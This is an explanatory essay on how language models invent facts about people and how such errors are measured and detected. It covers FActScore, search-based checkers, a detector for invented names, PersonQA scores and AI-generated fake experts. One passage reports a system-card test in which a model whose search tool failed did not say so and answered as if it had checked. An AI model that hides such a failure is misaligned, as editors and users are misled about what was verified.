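InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Perplexity's score roughly halved between the same groups, so searching the web didn't remove the problem. All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a biography than at the start. Newer models have long since replaced these versions, but the method is still in use.

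A magazine checker also breaks sentences into facts, but then looks for the best source for each one. FActScore relies only on Wikipedia, which OCCRP wouldn't accept as proof of anything important. FActScore also gives every fact the same weight, so a biography with 29 correct facts about Whitlock and one invented bribery conviction would score 97%. A checker would mark the conviction as legally risky and probably check it first.

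A fact can also be true without appearing in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. They had rejected seven only after reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention the claim. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Three others were annotators' mistakes, including a fact that appeared on a different Wikipedia page. Another five were opinions. Perplexity's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman called his achievements heroic in words that Wikipedia quotes from a Guardian writer. The biography repeated real words without quotation marks or attribution, which is the reverse of fabricating a quotation.

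Human annotation cost $4 per biography, so the researchers automated it. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. That accuracy applies only to averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out. The program is less reliable on individual facts, which are what an editor needs to check.

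The Wikipedia passages brought ChatGPT's judgments much closer to those of humans. It accepted 82.1% of InstructGPT's facts without the passages and 47.6% with them, while humans accepted 42.5%.

### Searching the web

Whitlock has no Wikipedia page, so a checker limited to Wikipedia could find no support for any claim about her. Later programs search the web instead. One of them, SAFE, extracts each claim from an answer, runs searches and judges the results. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches, which makes such checks slow and expensive.

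Obeso and colleagues also tested their own search-based checker. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pick out names, dates, places and citations in a text and search the web for evidence of each one. To measure its accuracy, they reworded Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The checker caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed.

Suppose a newsroom used this checker on 1,000 details about people, 50 of them false. It would catch about 40 of the false ones and flag about 150 true ones, so only about one warning in five would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and current ones probably do better. But the checker may do worse on most county officials, because less is written about them online than about people with Wikipedia pages.

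The program should also confirm that its searches worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that needs web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. If a checker's search fails and the model answers from memory, an editor may think a claim was checked when the model only guessed.

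### What PersonQA measures

OpenAI's PersonQA test consists of questions on publicly available facts about people, which models answer without browsing the web, according to the company's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). The test therefore measures what a model has memorized and how readily it guesses.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports an accuracy rate and a hallucination rate for three models. OpenAI doesn't state clearly what each rate is a share of. The table is based on the assumption that both are shares of all questions, in which case the remainder would be the questions a model didn't answer. Scores in the last column lose one point for each wrong answer, as in the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues.

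| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | +0.31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | +0.26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −0.12 |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worst, since smaller models know less about the world. More surprisingly, the newer o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones, because it made more claims overall. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand this result. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would put o3 first, but o1 would be safer for the people the questions are about.

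OpenAI's more recent system cards don't show whether this has improved. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) gives results only for SimpleQA, a general set of factual questions. The hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card don't include PersonQA results either. OpenAI instead tests new models on old ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

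Those conversations are closer to ordinary use than quiz questions, and the results are encouraging. But OpenAI doesn't report errors about people separately. It also selected conversations in which earlier models had failed, which may make newer models look better. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) said the Astra card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

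### A familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can switch off the model's default refusal even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. Obeso and colleagues cite another 2025 study that also found internal signals for known and unknown names.

People of middling fame may therefore be at particular risk. Their names appear in the training data often enough to seem familiar, but the facts about them may not appear often enough for the model to learn. Somebody who shares a name with a celebrity could also be at risk, because the model would recognize the name and might attach the celebrity's history to them. These are inferences from the mechanism, not measured results.

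### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues used the labels from their search-based checker to train a detector that needs no search. For each token a model processes, the detector takes the list of internal numbers produced at a late stage of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or other detail. A name made of several tokens gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

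The simplest version of the detector adds almost no computation, and a stronger version also makes small changes to the model. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the stronger version gave an invented detail a higher score than a genuine one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 71% for a rival method, which involves putting the same question to the model repeatedly and measuring how much its answers differ in meaning.

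A developer still has to choose the score at which the detector flags a detail. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine details, the stronger version caught 72% of the invented ones. In a biography with 40 names and dates, five of them invented, that version would catch three or four of the invented details and wrongly flag three or four genuine ones.

The detector worked almost as well on text from other models. A newsroom could therefore run a commercial chatbot's answer through an open model and read that model's internal signals. But detectors did less well on text from larger models, perhaps because larger models give correct details that the smaller model has never learned.

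The researchers also tried making a model abstain whenever the detector scored a token too high. Without the detector, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining more often made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider too great a loss for practical use.

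For claims about people, the detector's main weakness is that it looks for invented details, so it can miss false connections between real ones. In "Dana Whitlock pleaded guilty to bribery in 2019", the person, the crime and the year all exist, and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably identify such errors. It also worked on wrong answers to math problems, so it may pick up a more general sign of error, but they didn't test it on false accusations.

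### When an invention has its own web pages

A web search can seem to confirm a false claim if enough pages repeat it. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus. She had appeared in the media more than 30 times in recent months, giving advice on subjects from sunlight to retirement. Waugh's publication, Press Gazette, found no sign of her practice online and couldn't verify that she existed. Its analysis suggests that AI generated her photograph and much of her output. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, has removed her.

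A program checking whether Nicolaou is an art therapist would find articles in Forbes, Glamour and Vice, and profiles on Facebook and LinkedIn, and could easily mark the claim as supported. But the profiles all lead back to her page at Davincified, a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and the articles are no better as evidence if each outlet accepted her description of herself without checking it. The program should trace where each page got its information and count independent origins instead of pages. It should also look for a source that neither she nor the company controls, such as the university that supposedly trained her.

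The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has repeatedly found quotations attributed to employees who don't exist. *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Techdirt, 2026) names five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today quoted within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another article quoting a nonexistent executive director. These inventions are easier to expose than Nicolaou because a checker can compare the names with EFF's staff list.

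Repeated quotations attributed to real employees are harder to assess. EFF reported in 2025 that the technology site WinBuzzer had printed an invented quotation attributed to EFF lawyer Corynne McSherry, with a link to an article she had never written. The same journalist repeated the quotation in two later articles, so by the end of August a search could have found it in three places, all traceable to one dead link. The journalist, who also founded the site, blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations.

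Reference works can have the same weakness. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited the filmmaker Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for directing *Kick*, although another part of Wikipedia listed only one. The page cited a news article that didn't support the claim. FActScore would have marked the false claim as supported if its search had retrieved that page.

A user's question can also introduce an invented expert. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, had an AI interviewer question nine models on eight subjects and then introduce something false, such as a claim from a nonexistent professor. In 18% of the conversations, the reply scored below half for accuracy. The test was small, AI models did the scoring, and some models may simply have gone along with the interviewer. Still, a checker should verify the people a user mentions as well as those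 the model adds.

### Without a phone call

A New Yorker fact-checker would phone Whitlock to ask about the bribery conviction. A chatbot can't phone everyone it mentions, and most of those people wouldn't want to be called.

Official records can replace the call for some claims. A criminal conviction normally leaves a court record, but a remark at a county meeting may leave none. Suppose one claimed conviction in ten is invented and the available records contain 95% of genuine convictions. If a search finds no record, the chance that the claim is invented rises from 10% to about 69%.

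A 31% chance that the accusation is true doesn't justify printing it, so the program should require a record for any claim about a crime. It also has to match more than a name, because another Dana Whitlock may have a conviction, and only a date of birth or an address will tell the two apart. Even the right record can't replace everything a call to Whitlock provides. It may show that prosecutors charged her but not that they dropped the case a week later, which she would certainly mention.

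People can also ask for corrections, and European data protection law gives them a right to this when their personal data is inaccurate. But requests can be unreliable, as EFF found with publishers. The Arabian Post removed an article that quoted an invented EFF advocate, and WinBuzzer's founder apologized. Wander and WebProNews never answered, and WebProNews later published another false statement in McSherry's name.

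A person may never learn that a chatbot has made a false claim about them. Whitlock can find a false newspaper article by searching for her name, but she can't see what a chatbot tells her neighbour. If she finds out, the developer has to block the claim however it is worded. A correction process is therefore useful after a complaint but can't serve as the main check.

When asked about a private individual, a model without a source document should usually abstain. This may lose fewer correct answers than one would expect. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Despite guessing far more often, o4-mini got only 24% right, compared with 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. FActScore doesn't penalize abstention, so a developer who used it to compare models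 would also need to report how often each one declined.

Deciding who counts as private is harder. Whitlock holds public office, but few people outside her county have heard of her. A rule based on fame would also do little to protect well-known people, whose names are the most likely to switch off a model's refusal. The rule could instead depend on the evidence and the possible harm. A model could describe Whitlock's work on the bridge from the county's minutes, with a link, and refuse to discuss crimes, illnesses or family matters from memory. In training, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong job title would make guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, while a penalty of 99 points for a false accusation would raise that threshold to 99%.

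The wording of a refusal can also imply a claim. "I can't discuss Dana Whitlock's criminal record" suggests that she has one. It is safer for the model to say that it has no reliable information about her, and it should say the same about anyone else for whom it has no source. If it refused only when it would otherwise have said something damaging, users would soon learn to read the refusal as an accusation.
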